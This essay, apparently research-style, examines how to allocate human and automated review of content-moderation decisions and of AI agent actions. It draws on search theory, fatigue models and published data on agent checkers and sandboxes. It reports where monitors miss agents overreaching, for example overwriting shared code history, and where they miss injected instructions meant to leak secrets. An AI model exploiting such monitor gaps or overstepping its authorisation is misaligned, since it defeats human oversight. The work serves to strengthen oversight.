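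Reversal rates are a poor basis for comparing platforms, because they depend on who appeals and what the platform counts. Automattic classed 159 of 161 appeals as invalid, rejected two and approved none, according to its *Report Appeals*. Those results are little help in judging its original decisions. Accuracy figures are also hard to compare. TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 later proved accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Meta reports that it reversed 4.1% of automated decisions on Facebook and Instagram, but warns that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". Comparing the two figures would not show which company makes fewer mistakes.

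The European Commission points out that the number of decisions is easier to compare now that platforms must use a common template. Totals are still comparable only if they cover the same kinds of content. TikTok reported about 27.8 million removals under its Community Guidelines for the first half of 2025. Its total for the second half was about 112 million, but that figure also covered advertising and shop rules and included comments for the first time.

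### Whether speed causes mistakes

Moderators describe severe pressure, which very likely affects some of their decisions. But there is little direct evidence that they become less accurate when they work faster, work longer hours or view distressing material.

Two experiments provide some evidence about speed but don't settle the question. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), 25 experienced Snapchat moderators each judged 2,400 posts under three conditions in random order, and structured explanations of why a post might break the rules made them faster. Faster decisions can therefore sometimes result from better information rather than carelessness. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) timed 1,854 members of the public as they judged which of two posts was more likely to break a policy. Participants chose their own pace, so their times can't show what would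 happen if an employer cut the time available.

Research on distressing material has mostly measured the harm to moderators. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines about problems including anxiety, depression and stress. That harm matters regardless of its effect on accuracy, but the survey can't show whether distressed moderators miss more violations.

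Park et al. (2025), in *HateBuffer*, tested a tool that hides the target of a hateful comment and paraphrases the offensive parts. The tool made no significant difference to people's accuracy or to the share of hateful comments they caught. Distress may have little effect on decisions in a short experiment. Alternatively, the softer wording may have helped people concentrate but removed clues they needed, and the two effects cancelled out.

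The best evidence on how long hours affect accuracy comes from other kinds of work, such as the experiments on watchkeeping, and may not apply to content moderation. A proper test would randomly assign moderators to different quotas and shift lengths, then add posts to their queues for which the correct decision has already been agreed. Platforms could easily run such a test, since they already audit moderators' decisions.

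### From order of arrival to a ranked queue

A moderator who reviews reports in order of arrival may spend the morning on posts nobody is reading while a dangerous one spreads. According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), Facebook had stopped relying on chronological order by August 2020 and instead ranked posts by how severe the harm could be, how fast they were spreading and how likely they were to break the rules. It removed some near-certain violations automatically and left less certain cases to people.

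A simple way to combine the three factors is to multiply them:

**priority = likelihood of violation × severity × expected further views**

When two posts are equally severe, reviewers should first see the one likely to expose more people to violating content, even if it is less likely to break the rules. For example, a post that is 90% likely to break the rules and will get 100 more views has 90 expected views of violating content. One that is 20% likely to break them but will get 50,000 more views has 10,000. The severity factor has to be large for a post such as a credible threat, which can be dangerous even if only one person reads it.

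Tonneau and colleagues measured how much ranking can help, using tweets from one day in September 2022, before Twitter was sold. Only 0.29% of the tweets, or one in 345, were hateful. The best models couldn't reliably separate hateful tweets from merely offensive ones, but the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores included about half of all the hateful ones. Roughly one tweet in 22 in that group was hateful. Ranking therefore let reviewers find many more hateful tweets for the same effort, and made those tweets less rare among the ones they reviewed.

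Twitter's actual enforcement was very different. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and those that were violent or had more engagement were no more likely to have disappeared than the rest. Tonneau and colleagues then simulated a review queue ranked by predicted hatefulness and early engagement. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, the queue prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% in English would have cost about 1.3% of annual revenue, so the main limit was how many moderators the company paid. The simulation doesn't test whether moderators under a quota would decide carefully.

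Results also varied widely between languages, which the average does not show. With reported staffing, the simulated queue achieved meaningful reductions in English, French and German but left Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, all widely spoken, "effectively unmoderated". Smaller languages can have almost no reviewers. Meta listed 635 people for German content on Facebook and Instagram in 2025, three each for Estonian and Latvian, one for Maltese and none for Irish.

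Appeals don't reliably expose such gaps. On Facebook, Meta reversed 6.3% of automated decisions on Irish content and 20.6% on Spanish content, for which it had 3,045 reviewers. The lower Irish rate could mean that the software is better at Irish, that fewer Irish speakers appealed, or that nobody competent reviewed their appeals.

Meta now expects AI to close the language gap. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes systems that cover the languages of 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages before. In November 2026 the company said its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. But employees told The Guardian that the systems often failed to understand nuance, particularly outside English, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026). Both could be right, since the systems could be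 better on average but worse in some languages.

### Estimating what users still see

Of the hate speech Facebook removed in 2021, its software found more than 97% before any user reported it. This figure leaves out hate speech that Facebook didn't remove, and Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) acknowledges that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Leaked documents that Tonneau and colleagues cite suggest that Facebook removed only about 5% of hateful content that year.

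Meta's preferred measure is prevalence, the share of all views that went to violating content. To estimate it, people label the content in a random sample of views. The main advantage, according to Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019), is that the sample includes posts that nobody reported and no software flagged. In the second quarter of 2026, violent and graphic content received 20 to 21 of every 10,000 views on Facebook. For very rare violations, Meta can give only an upper limit on prevalence. Pinterest uses a model to sample likely violations more often and then corrects for the uneven sampling, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes.

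Measured prevalence depends on how the sampled posts are labelled. The measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. Meta also said that its next reports would use AI in measuring prevalence. The next report showed nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credited AI enforcement, but some of the drop could come from the change in measurement. If similar models enforce the rules and label the samples, they may also miss the same posts in both roles.

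A global average can hide serious failures in a small language. Suppose a language accounts for 0.1% of all views, and the share of its views that contain violating content rises from 0.2% to 2%. If nothing changes elsewhere, the global figure rises only from 0.2% to 0.2018%, too little to notice in a published range. Finding the problem would require a separate sample for that language.

### From posts to agent actions

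Ranking by severity and likelihood should carry over to AI agents, with the number of files, customers or machines an action could affect replacing expected views. But a ranked queue helps moderators partly because a post does its harm gradually, as people see it. A moderator who reviews it an hour late can still prevent most of the harm if most readers haven't seen it yet. A command that deletes a database does all its damage at once, so a reviewer has to check it before it runs, and an agent could sit idle for a long time while a low-ranked command waits in the queue.

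Mistakes are also easier to reverse in moderation than in the review of AI actions. Facebook restored 786,034 removed items in six months. Restoring a post doesn't bring back the readers it lost, though, and removing a harmful one doesn't undo the views it already had. Some agent actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone at all, so a catch rate that is tolerable for posts may be far too low for those actions.

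Complaints would be a more lopsided record of reviewers' errors with AI agents than with posts. Platforms hear from users whose posts were wrongly removed and from readers who come across harmful posts that were left up. A developer will quickly notice if a reviewer blocks a harmless command, but may never learn that an approved one copied a secret. An organisation that judged its reviewers by complaints would therefore hear mostly about false alarms, and would push reviewers to approve more.

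## Working out how much to review

A ranked queue puts the most dangerous items in front of reviewers first, but someone still has to decide how long reviewers should spend on each item and how far down the list they should go. Both can be calculated if we assume how a reviewer's chance of noticing harm grows with the time spent looking.

Bartolucci and Vivo's exponential curve has a simpler form if enough time would reveal every error. A reviewer who studies a harmful action for *t* minutes then notices the harm with this probability:

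**catch rate = 1 − e^(−κt)**

As before, κ is the reviewer's skill. If κ is 1 per minute, a reviewer catches 63% of harmful actions with one minute of review, 86% with two and 95% with three.

### Equal risk favours full review

If a reviewer has 300 minutes to check 1,000 actions and can't tell in advance which are risky, spreading the time evenly would allow 18 seconds per action and catch 25.9% of the harmful ones. Checking a random half for 36 seconds each would catch 45% of the harmful actions in that half, or 22.6% of the total. Checking a random tenth for three minutes each would catch 95% of the harmful actions in that tenth, but only 9.5% of the total.

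Full review works best because the first few seconds on an unopened action are worth more than the next few seconds on one the reviewer has already studied. Moving time from actions that have had more to actions that have had less always helps, until all have the same amount. Srivastava, Carli and colleagues (2010) reach the same conclusion in *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* for any curve on which the gains shrink from the first second. They studied a person watching surveillance camera feeds, but the mathematics doesn't depend on that setting.

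So if nobody knows which actions are riskier, full review is the best use of a fixed amount of time, even though it misses three-quarters of the harm in this example. The result reverses if some actions are known to be riskier than others, or if the reviewer needs some minimum time before noticing anything.

### Unequal risk

Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 actions each have a 10% chance of being harmful, and the other 950 each have a 0.1% chance. On average the first group contains 5 harmful actions and the second 0.95, which makes 5.95 in total. The reviewer still has 300 minutes.

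| Plan | Time on each of the 50 | Time on each of the 950 | Harmful actions caught, out of 5.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal time | 18 seconds | 18 seconds | 1.54 |
| Only the risky 50 | 6 minutes | none | 4.99 |
| Best possible | 4.7 minutes | about 4 seconds | 5.02 |

Ignoring 950 of the 1,000 actions more than triples the number of harmful ones caught. The best plan looks at every action, but it catches only 0.03 more harmful actions than the plan that ignores 950.

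The method for finding the best plan comes from the search for submarines. Richardson (1986), in *Search Theory*, traces it to a US Navy research group in the Second World War, and lists later uses that include the 1966 search for a hydrogen bomb lost off the coast of Spain. Koopman (1957), whose wartime work founded the field, set out the theory in a series of three papers. A searcher has a limited number of hours and a map showing how likely the target is to be in each place. Replace the places with actions and the target with harm, and the problem is the reviewer's. (A search usually has one target and a batch of actions may contain several harmful ones, but the expected number caught follows the same formula.)

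Let action *i* have a probability pᵢ of being harmful, and let the reviewer spend tᵢ minutes on it. The expected number of harmful actions caught is the sum of pᵢ(1 − e^(−κtᵢ)) over all the actions, and the times must add up to the total available. After tᵢ minutes, further time on action *i* catches harm at a rate of κpᵢe^(−κtᵢ) per minute. If two reviewed actions had different rates, the reviewer could catch more by moving a few seconds from the lower to the higher. In the best plan, therefore, every reviewed action ends at the same rate, λ, and any action that starts below λ gets no time. Solving for tᵢ gives:

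**tᵢ = (1/κ) × ln(κpᵢ/λ) if κpᵢ is greater than λ, and otherwise 0**

The last step is to choose λ so that the review times add up to 300 minutes. In the example, each risky action is 100 times as likely to be harmful as each of the others, so it gets ln(100) ≈ 4.605 minutes more. If the others get *t* minutes each, then 50(*t* + 4.605) + 950*t* = 300, which gives *t* ≈ 0.07 minutes, or about 4 seconds.

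*On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) describes the idea behind the rule as putting effort wherever the current rate of return is highest. A reviewer could follow it without algebra by starting with the riskiest actions, checking them until they seem about as safe as the next group, and then dividing the time between both groups. In the example, each risky action has about a 1 in 1,070 chance of containing harm that the reviewer missed after 4.7 minutes of review, and each of the other actions has about the same chance after 4 seconds.

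Because review time grows with the logarithm of risk, an action that is 100 times as risky deserves a few more minutes, not 100 times as long. The rule also accounts for severity if pᵢ is multiplied by the damage the action would do, so a 0.1% chance of leaking a customer database deserves as much time as a 10% chance of something a hundredth as bad. κ can also differ between actions, and it is zero when the prompt doesn't show the harm.

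Whether a reviewer should spend any time on the safer actions depends on how much time is available. In *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, Engler (1970) considers a search of two stretches of sea and finds that below a certain amount of search time, the less promising stretch should not be searched. In the example, that threshold is 230 minutes, so a reviewer with less time should spend all of it on the 50 risky actions.

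With far more time, full review becomes the better choice. Checking only the 50 can catch at most 5 of the 5.95 harmful actions, however long the reviewer takes. Dividing the time equally among all 1,000 actions catches more once the reviewer has more than about 1,835 minutes (31 hours), or nearly two minutes per action. An organisation that can give every action that much real attention would lose safety by ignoring the other 950.

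All of this assumes that the risk estimates are correct. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) distinguishes a searcher's believed chance of success from the true chance, and the standard plan maximises the believed one. But the plan in the example can beat equal time even with quite bad estimates. If the 50 supposedly risky actions contained only half of the harmful actions instead of 84%, the plan would catch 3.1 of the 5.95, still twice as many as equal time. It falls behind equal time only when the 50 contain less than about 21% of the harmful actions. If the 50 were no riskier than a random 50, they would contain 5% of the harmful actions, and the plan would catch 0.7.

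### A minimum reading time

The best plan in the table spends 4 seconds on each of 950 actions. In 4 seconds, nobody can find out where a path leads or remember what the user asked for. The exponential curve gives those seconds some value only because it starts rising immediately.

In some models of human decisions, a very short review achieves little. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) assumes that an operator gathers no evidence during the time it takes to perceive the task and make the physical response. Srivastava and colleagues use an S-shaped curve, on which the chance of a correct decision stays low until some critical time and then jumps. They show that when tasks are identical, the best policy may be to drop some and divide the time equally among the rest. If f(*t*) is the catch rate after *t* minutes and the reviewer has *T* minutes in total, the best number of tasks,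 *m*, is the one that maximizes *m* × f(*T*/*m*).

In the earlier example of 1,000 equally risky actions and 300 minutes, full review allows 18 seconds per action. If the reviewer needs the first 15 seconds to work out what the action is, and the exponential curve begins only after that, 3 useful seconds remain and the catch rate falls from 25.9% to 4.9%. The best policy is then to check about 340 randomly chosen actions for 53 seconds each. The reviewer catches 47% of the harm in that third, or 16% of the total, which is more than three times what full review catches.

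If the risks are also unequal, the best plan no longer includes 4-second glances. With the same 15-second delay, the reviewer spends about five and a half minutes on each of the 50 risky actions and 53 seconds on each of 29 of the other 950. Reviewing those 29 barely matters, because it adds only 0.003 to the expected number of harmful actions caught. Spending equal time on every action would catch only 0.29 of the 5.95 harmful actions expected.

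Delay has a similar effect. When tasks lose value while they wait, Srivastava and colleagues find that the best time to spend on each one shrinks as they lose value faster, until a critical point where it drops straight to zero. In this model, it is best either to review an action properly or to skip it, and never to clear a backlog by glancing at every item.

The curve for approving an agent's commands could have either shape. De Guenin (1961) pointed out in *Optimum Distribution of Effort* that the exponential form suits many military searches but has definite drawbacks elsewhere. A team could estimate its own curve by planting errors and comparing how often reviewers catch them after 5, 20 and 60 seconds. It would be better to assign these times at random, because people take longer over prompts that already look suspicious, which would skew the comparison.

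### Adding fatigue

The discussion so far has assumed that the reviewer is as sharp on the last action as on the first. Turan's simulation drops that assumption. It uses 125 actions that a coding agent might take, each of which Turan labelled by hand as safe, needing approval, or needing to be blocked. The last two groups, 83 actions in total, count as dangerous. A guard made up of fixed rules and a language model gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run without review and the rest go to a reviewer, so lowering the threshold increases the share reviewed.

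The reviewer's reliability depends on *n*, the number of actions reviewed so far, and on a capacity, *C*:

**reliability = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)]**

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further action, until it reaches a floor of 20% at the 65th. Dangerous actions can get through because the guard never escalated them or because the reviewer was too tired to stop them.

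| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through at full escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, full review lets through about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions, while escalating 64% lets through about 35. The best share to escalate rises with capacity.

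The shape of this result follows from Turan's assumption that reviewers become less reliable as they review more. If their reliability were constant, at any level, escalating everything would stop the most danger. Turan also chose the slope of 0.02 and the floor of 0.2 without basing them on experiments with reviewers of agents. The assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect is generous, so real reviewers would let more danger through whatever share of actions is escalated.

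The 64% isn't a target to copy either. Turan's test set is deliberately full of hard cases, and two-thirds of its actions are dangerous, so a guard that escalated much less would be bound to miss a lot. In ordinary work, where perhaps 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, the best share to escalate could be far lower. If Turan's reviewer with a capacity of 25 checked the 1,000 actions from the earlier example in random order, they would catch 1.4 of the 5.95 harmful ones. They would catch 4.35 if they checked only the 50 risky actions.

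### Why a random subset doesn't help

If fatigue depends only on how many actions a reviewer has already checked, cutting actions of any kind doesn't necessarily help a tired reviewer do better, though one might conclude otherwise from a model like Turan's.

Let r(*n*) be the reviewer's catch rate on the *n*th action they check, and let every action have the same chance *p* of being harmful. A reviewer who checks a random *m* of the *N* actions catches *p* × [r(1) + r(2) + … + r(*m*)] harmful actions on average. Checking all *N* adds the terms r(*m* + 1) to r(*N*) to the sum, and none of them can be negative because a catch rate is never below zero. Full review therefore catches at least as many harmful actions on average as reviewing any random subset, however steeply the catch rate falls.

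By Turan's formula, with a capacity of 25 and the actions in random order, the reviewer would stop about 48% of the dangerous ones by checking all 125, and about 41% by checking a random 80. Selection therefore has to be better than random to beat full review under this kind of fatigue. When the guard escalates 64% of the actions, which is also about 80, the reviewer stops 58% of the dangerous ones. The improvement comes entirely from the guard's selection: most of the actions it leaves out are safe, so the dangerous ones reach the reviewer earlier.

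If the reviewer could check the 50 risky actions first and then the other 950, they would catch 4.54 of the 5.95 harmful ones, slightly more than if they stopped after the 50. The improvement comes entirely from the order of review, and stopping early only saves time. For finished work, such as a batch of file edits, this is a reason to keep full review and check the riskiest actions first. But an agent's live commands arrive in the order the task produces them, and a reviewer can't check this afternoon's risky command before this morning's routine ones, so they can only reach it fresh by skipping some of the routine ones.

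Fatigue may also depend on how fast requests come rather than how many there have been. *Optimal Remote Estimation Over Use-Dependent Packet-Drop Channels* (2016) models an operator managing several drones who is more likely to drop a task when the average number of requests over the last few time steps is high. In every case simulated, the best rule for when to interrupt the operator was a threshold. Under this kind of overload, an extra request can worsen nearby reviews by more than its own review contributes, so reviewing a random sample can stop more harm than reviewing everything. Suppose a reviewer catches 20% of harmful actions at 100 requests an hour and 90% at 25 an hour. Sending them a random quarter of the actions would stop 22.5% of the harm, slightly more than sending everything. A minimum reading time also favors random selection, because each extra action takes useful seconds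 from the others.

It is therefore worth finding out which kind of fatigue a team has. If the catch rate recovers when requests slow down, sending reviewers fewer requests helps however those requests are selected. If the catch rate depends only on the running total of requests, sending fewer helps only when the selection uses some information about risk.

### Warming up, and learning when to defer

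Turan's reviewer starts at their best, whereas Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, use a performance curve that first rises. Their system, FALCON, is an example of learning to defer, in which a program learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a human expert. Most earlier systems treated the expert's accuracy as fixed. FALCON counts the cases it has already passed on and uses that count in deciding whether to pass on another.

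The expert's accuracy after *n* cases has two phases. Until it peaks at case *a*, it follows:

**accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n/a)²**

After that it falls along an S-shaped curve towards a floor:

**accuracy = floor + (peak − floor)/(1 + e^(k(n − b)))**

The decline is steepest at case *b*, and *k* sets how steep it is. One example curve starts at 80%, rises to 90% a tenth of the way through a session and then falls towards 60%, dropping fastest a little past the middle. Only cases that go to the expert add to fatigue, and each session starts afresh.

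A warm-up period complicates the advice to send reviewers less, because a reviewer who gets three escalations a day might never finish warming up. *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022) makes a related assumption, that operators work fastest in an intermediate mental state and slow down on either side of it. The argument about random subsets still holds with a warm-up, because it doesn't depend on the curve falling.

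FALCON was more accurate than four earlier systems on all four sets of images. Its lead depended on how quickly the simulated expert tired. On one set of everyday pictures, its overall score was 79.6 against 78.8 for the best rival when the expert stayed alert, and 72.4 against 67.4 when the expert tired rapidly. Dividing the cases between human and machine beat giving them all to either one when the expert tired at a normal or rapid rate, but brought no clear gain when the expert hardly tired.

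The experts in these tests were simulated and made errors at random, whereas real reviewers find some cases harder than others. Zhang and colleagues did run one test with a fatigue curve from a 1997 study of real radiologists, whose success at spotting problems in mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. The radiologists showed no warm-up and declined far less than Turan's reviewer, who at a capacity of 25 is down to 20% after 65 actions. The steepness of the curve is therefore the main unknown for anyone using these models to plan a real process.

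### What a minute of review is worth

The examples with 300 minutes don't explain how that total was chosen. A manager can usually pay for more review time, and reviewers can usually take time from other work, so it helps to put a value on each minute. The λ in Koopman's rule gives that value as the amount of harm that one more minute of review would catch. The reviewer should stop when that minute would be worth more elsewhere.

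Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies this to a person checking a draft written by AI. In the main example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair if found, and 600 minutes to deal with if missed. Checking is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that level, the best checking time is 5 × ln(chance of an error/0.85%) minutes. This comes to about 12 minutes per draft if the AI gets 10% of its drafts wrong, and 50 seconds if it gets 1% wrong.

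In both cases, an error slips through in 0.85% of drafts. A more accurate AI saves the ideal checker time but doesn't make the finished work safer, until the AI is accurate enough to go unchecked. Making errors quicker to find reduces how many get through. For agents, this suggests that showing what a command would change might improve safety more than a somewhat better agent would. The exact figures depend on the exponential curve, and Lijo finds that the rate doesn't stay constant with other curves.

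Underestimating the AI's error rate loses more time than overestimating it. Someone who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it does appears to save about 12 minutes per draft, but loses 33.5 once the missed errors are counted. Someone who thinks it errs ten times as often as it does loses only 7. Lijo tested underestimation on an AI reviewer that was given a series of short reports with nine figures each to check. When its instructions understated the error rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer figures per report and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of reports, compared with none when it had the true rate. The test used one model with explicit costs in its instructions, so the result supports the logic of the argument but is only weak evidence about people.

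The same reasoning lies behind Bartolucci and Vivo's result that reviewers with a long queue should check less. Let θ be the cost of delaying everything else by spending an hour on one item, and *K* the loss if an error escapes. A reviewer who wants the lowest total cost should skip every item whose chance of error is below this threshold:

**threshold = θ/(κK)**

Items whose chance of error is above the threshold θ get (1/κ) × ln(chance of error/θ) hours of review. This is Koopman's rule again, with θ rising as the queue gets longer.

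A riskier mix of work can reduce checking further. In one calculation, Bartolucci and Vivo make high-risk items more common while keeping the arrival rate the same. Those items need more checking, so the queue grows, and the threshold settles at 33% instead of 11%. An item with a 50% chance of error would get about 13 minutes of review instead of 46. Telling the reviewer to be more careful would help little. More reviewers or faster ways to check would lower the threshold.

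*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) studies the earlier decision of whether to send a case to the queue at all. Its model has an automated system whose reliability changes over time and a fixed team of experts. The best policy sends fewer cases when the backlog is long and more when the automated system has become less reliable. A fixed risk threshold can't make both adjustments. The backlog can also grow as reliability falls, because a system that starts to fail produces more cases that need an expert.

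If keeping risk acceptable means escalating 70 cases an hour and the experts can only judge 60, no threshold can both keep risk acceptable and stop the queue from growing without end. Wang and Rachev call this boundary a capacity phase transition, beyond which no policy can maintain safety standards with a finite queue. Full review reaches it first, since it escalates everything. In practice, reviewers start clicking faster, which keeps the queue finite but leaves a process that is full review only on paper.

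### A break-even test

A team doesn't have to settle on a curve for time, fatigue or queues before choosing between full and selective review. All of them affect the outcome through the catch rate, which planted errors can measure directly. Selective review stops more harm if:

**coverage × catch rate on selected actions > catch rate under full load**

Dividing both sides by the catch rate on selected actions gives the coverage that the selector needs:

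**coverage needed = catch rate under full load/catch rate on selected actions**

| Case | Catch rate under full load | Catch rate when fresh or less busy | Coverage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 minutes: all 1,000 actions or the risky 50 | 25.9% | 99.8% | 26% |
| Turan's tiring reviewer: all 1,000 actions or the risky 50 | 24% | 87% | 27% |
| Anthropic's testers: whole study or early prompts | 13.6% | about 17% | 80% |
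| Radiologists: end or start of 100 readings | 66% | 78% | 85% |

In the first two rows, which rest on assumptions, the 50 risky actions contain 84% of the harm, so selective review easily does better than full review. In the last two, which use measured declines in people's performance, a selector would have to find at least four-fifths of the harmful actions to match full review. For the radiologists the true requirement is higher than 85%, because their average over all 100 readings must have been better than their 66% at the end.

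The measured fatigue isn't, by itself, a good reason to review less. Anthropic's testers missed more than four-fifths of the planted commands even early in their sessions, so preventing fatigue would have changed little. Besides shortening sessions, selective review has to give people enough time to investigate, or show them actions that are harmful often enough that they expect to find harm.

To run the test, a team needs two measurements under realistic conditions. It first plants errors in the full stream at the normal volume and counts how many the reviewers stop. It then plants the same kinds of errors before the selector and counts how many the selector or the reviewers stop. Comparing the two totals is safer than multiplying separate measurements of coverage and catch rate. A selector may mostly pick out harmful actions that look alarming, which people also find easiest to catch, and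 a catch rate measured on those doesn't show how well people would catch subtle ones.

Small samples make the estimate of needed coverage imprecise. Suppose a team plants 100 errors under full load and its reviewers stop 20, then plants 100 under a lighter load and they stop 90. The coverage needed to match full review is 22% on these figures, but given the uncertainty in both catch rates, it could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 33%. A selector that finds 25% of the harmful actions might therefore be worse than full review, while one that finds 60% would almost certainly be better.

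The team should also repeat the calculation, weighting each planted error by the damage it would have done, because the simple test counts all harms equally.

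## Choosing which actions a person should see

Selective review works better than full review only if the selection method catches enough of the harmful actions. Developers can select actions in four main ways: by setting fixed rules, confining the agent, using an automated checker, or relying on the agent to ask for help. Most products combine several of these methods because each misses a different kind of harm.

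### Fixed rules

A fixed rule blocks an action, or sends it to a person, based on features a simple program can recognise. The most useful rules concern whether anyone can undo the action, how many people or machines it can affect, and how much money it moves. A shop might let an agent edit a test copy of its website freely, but require a person to approve mass emails, deletions from the live database and refunds over £500.

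According to Anthropic's documentation, a deny rule in Claude Code blocks a command in every mode, even the one that skips approvals, and an ask rule prompts the user even when the automated checker is on. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro deny the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and its contents, and leave the rest to the checker. One of them also checks work that goes to other people, reading each review Claude Code writes of a colleague's code before it is sent.

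A fixed rule catches every action that matches it, takes almost no computation, and can't be swayed by an agent's persuasive explanation. But many dangers don't have a recognisable form. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that developers write for Claude Code in plain language with the controls built into the product. No permission pattern can enforce "never commit secrets", because patterns match commands, file paths and web domains without inspecting content. An automated count found a matching control for 16.6% of the written rules, but this figure is too high because human annotators confirmed only about a third of the matches.

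Rules with a threshold also miss harm that stays below it. An agent that issues twenty £400 refunds never triggers the £500 rule, though a daily limit would stop it.

People quickly notice a rule that is too strict because it interrupts them needlessly, but a gap in a rule goes unnoticed until an action that needed review gets through. Still, a fixed rule is easy to test because it treats the same command the same way every time.

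### Confinement

Confinement limits what an agent can reach, so most of its actions can't do serious harm and need no review. Codex's default sandbox lets the agent read files, edit inside a chosen folder and run local commands, but not use the network. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The selector then only has to detect whether an action needs to leave the sandbox, which is much easier than judging whether it is dangerous.

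CAPER, the system from *Shall We Approve?*, gathers evidence by running a proposed command in a sandbox. It saves a copy of the agent's workspace, runs the command with the network switched off, and gives an AI model a short report of what the command read, changed or tried to contact. CAPER keeps the changes if the model approves; otherwise it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why. In tests where a project's own tools hid the damage, CAPER blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and stopped only 1.0% of the matching harmless tasks. Without the report, the same model blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks, and it did no better on them when it had to predict a command's effects instead of observing them. The sandbox added about half a second to each approved command.

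Confinement doesn't prevent harm from actions inside the boundary. An agent allowed to edit a project can also delete a day's unsaved work there, or write a faulty script that a developer later runs elsewhere. *Shall We Approve?* left Codex's checker out of its comparison because most of the harms in its tests would happen inside the default sandbox and never reach the checker. CAPER can restore the workspace, but it can't take back data that has already left it.

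When the boundary is too tight, tasks stall and requests pile up. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users then switch to a mode with no sandbox. *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for its checker, advises widening the boundary in small steps, such as adding one scratch folder or allowing one specific test command. When the boundary is too loose, nobody notices, because the agent has no reason to ask for approval.

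### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic published the design of its checker, called auto mode, on 25 March 2026. Claude Code first lets through tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and commands that the user's narrower rules allow. It then lets through edits to files inside the project, because version control can usually undo them. Everything else goes to the checker, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

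The checker works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, and its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model examines the same material again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions stopped (10,000 real tool calls) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
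|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check cuts the number of harmless actions stopped from about 850 to 40 in every 10,000, but it lets through about five more of the 52 overreaching actions. Its miss rate was 17%, but with only 52 cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often actions are harmful. If 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, the slower check lets through about one more harmful action and avoids about 800 false alarms. To match the slower check, a person replacing it would have to stop about 89% of the harmful actions the filter had flagged while sorting through the 850 false alarms. In Anthropic's August study, the testers caught 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

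In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the agent might overwrite the shared history of the code. The request is related to the overwrite but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

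After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. A person gets involved after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Trębacz and colleagues described OpenAI's version on 30 April 2026. The agent works inside the sandbox until it needs to leave, for instance to reach a website or edit a file elsewhere. It then has to request approval from a second agent, whose only job is to decide whether that action should run. The second agent receives the user's messages, the first agent's visible updates, and its tool calls with their results. It can also look things up without changing anything.

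Of the 720 requests in the snapshot, Auto-review approved 713 and denied 7. After four denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With each denial, the agent is instructed not to pursue the same result by another route. According to OpenAI, Auto-review also interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. A user can authorise one retry of a denied action, but Auto-review still checks the retry and may deny it.

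A person who spent a minute on each of the 720 requests would need 12 hours, and the checker in auto mode also handles more actions than a person could manage to review. For most teams, the realistic alternative to full review is therefore to have a machine review many actions and a person review a few.

However, the checker has already refused the three actions that reach the user. The user can correct a false alarm among them, but never sees the 713 approvals, where any misses would be. A team that wants people to catch the checker's mistakes has to send them some actions regardless of its verdict, for example with an ask rule for every change to a live database.

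### Newer and harder tests

In OpenAI's own tests in April, Auto-review stopped 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions. It also stopped 99.3% of attempts to use instructions hidden in what the agent read to make it leak secrets or run hostile code. That rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included deletions and data tampering, though OpenAI considered most of the additional misses minor.

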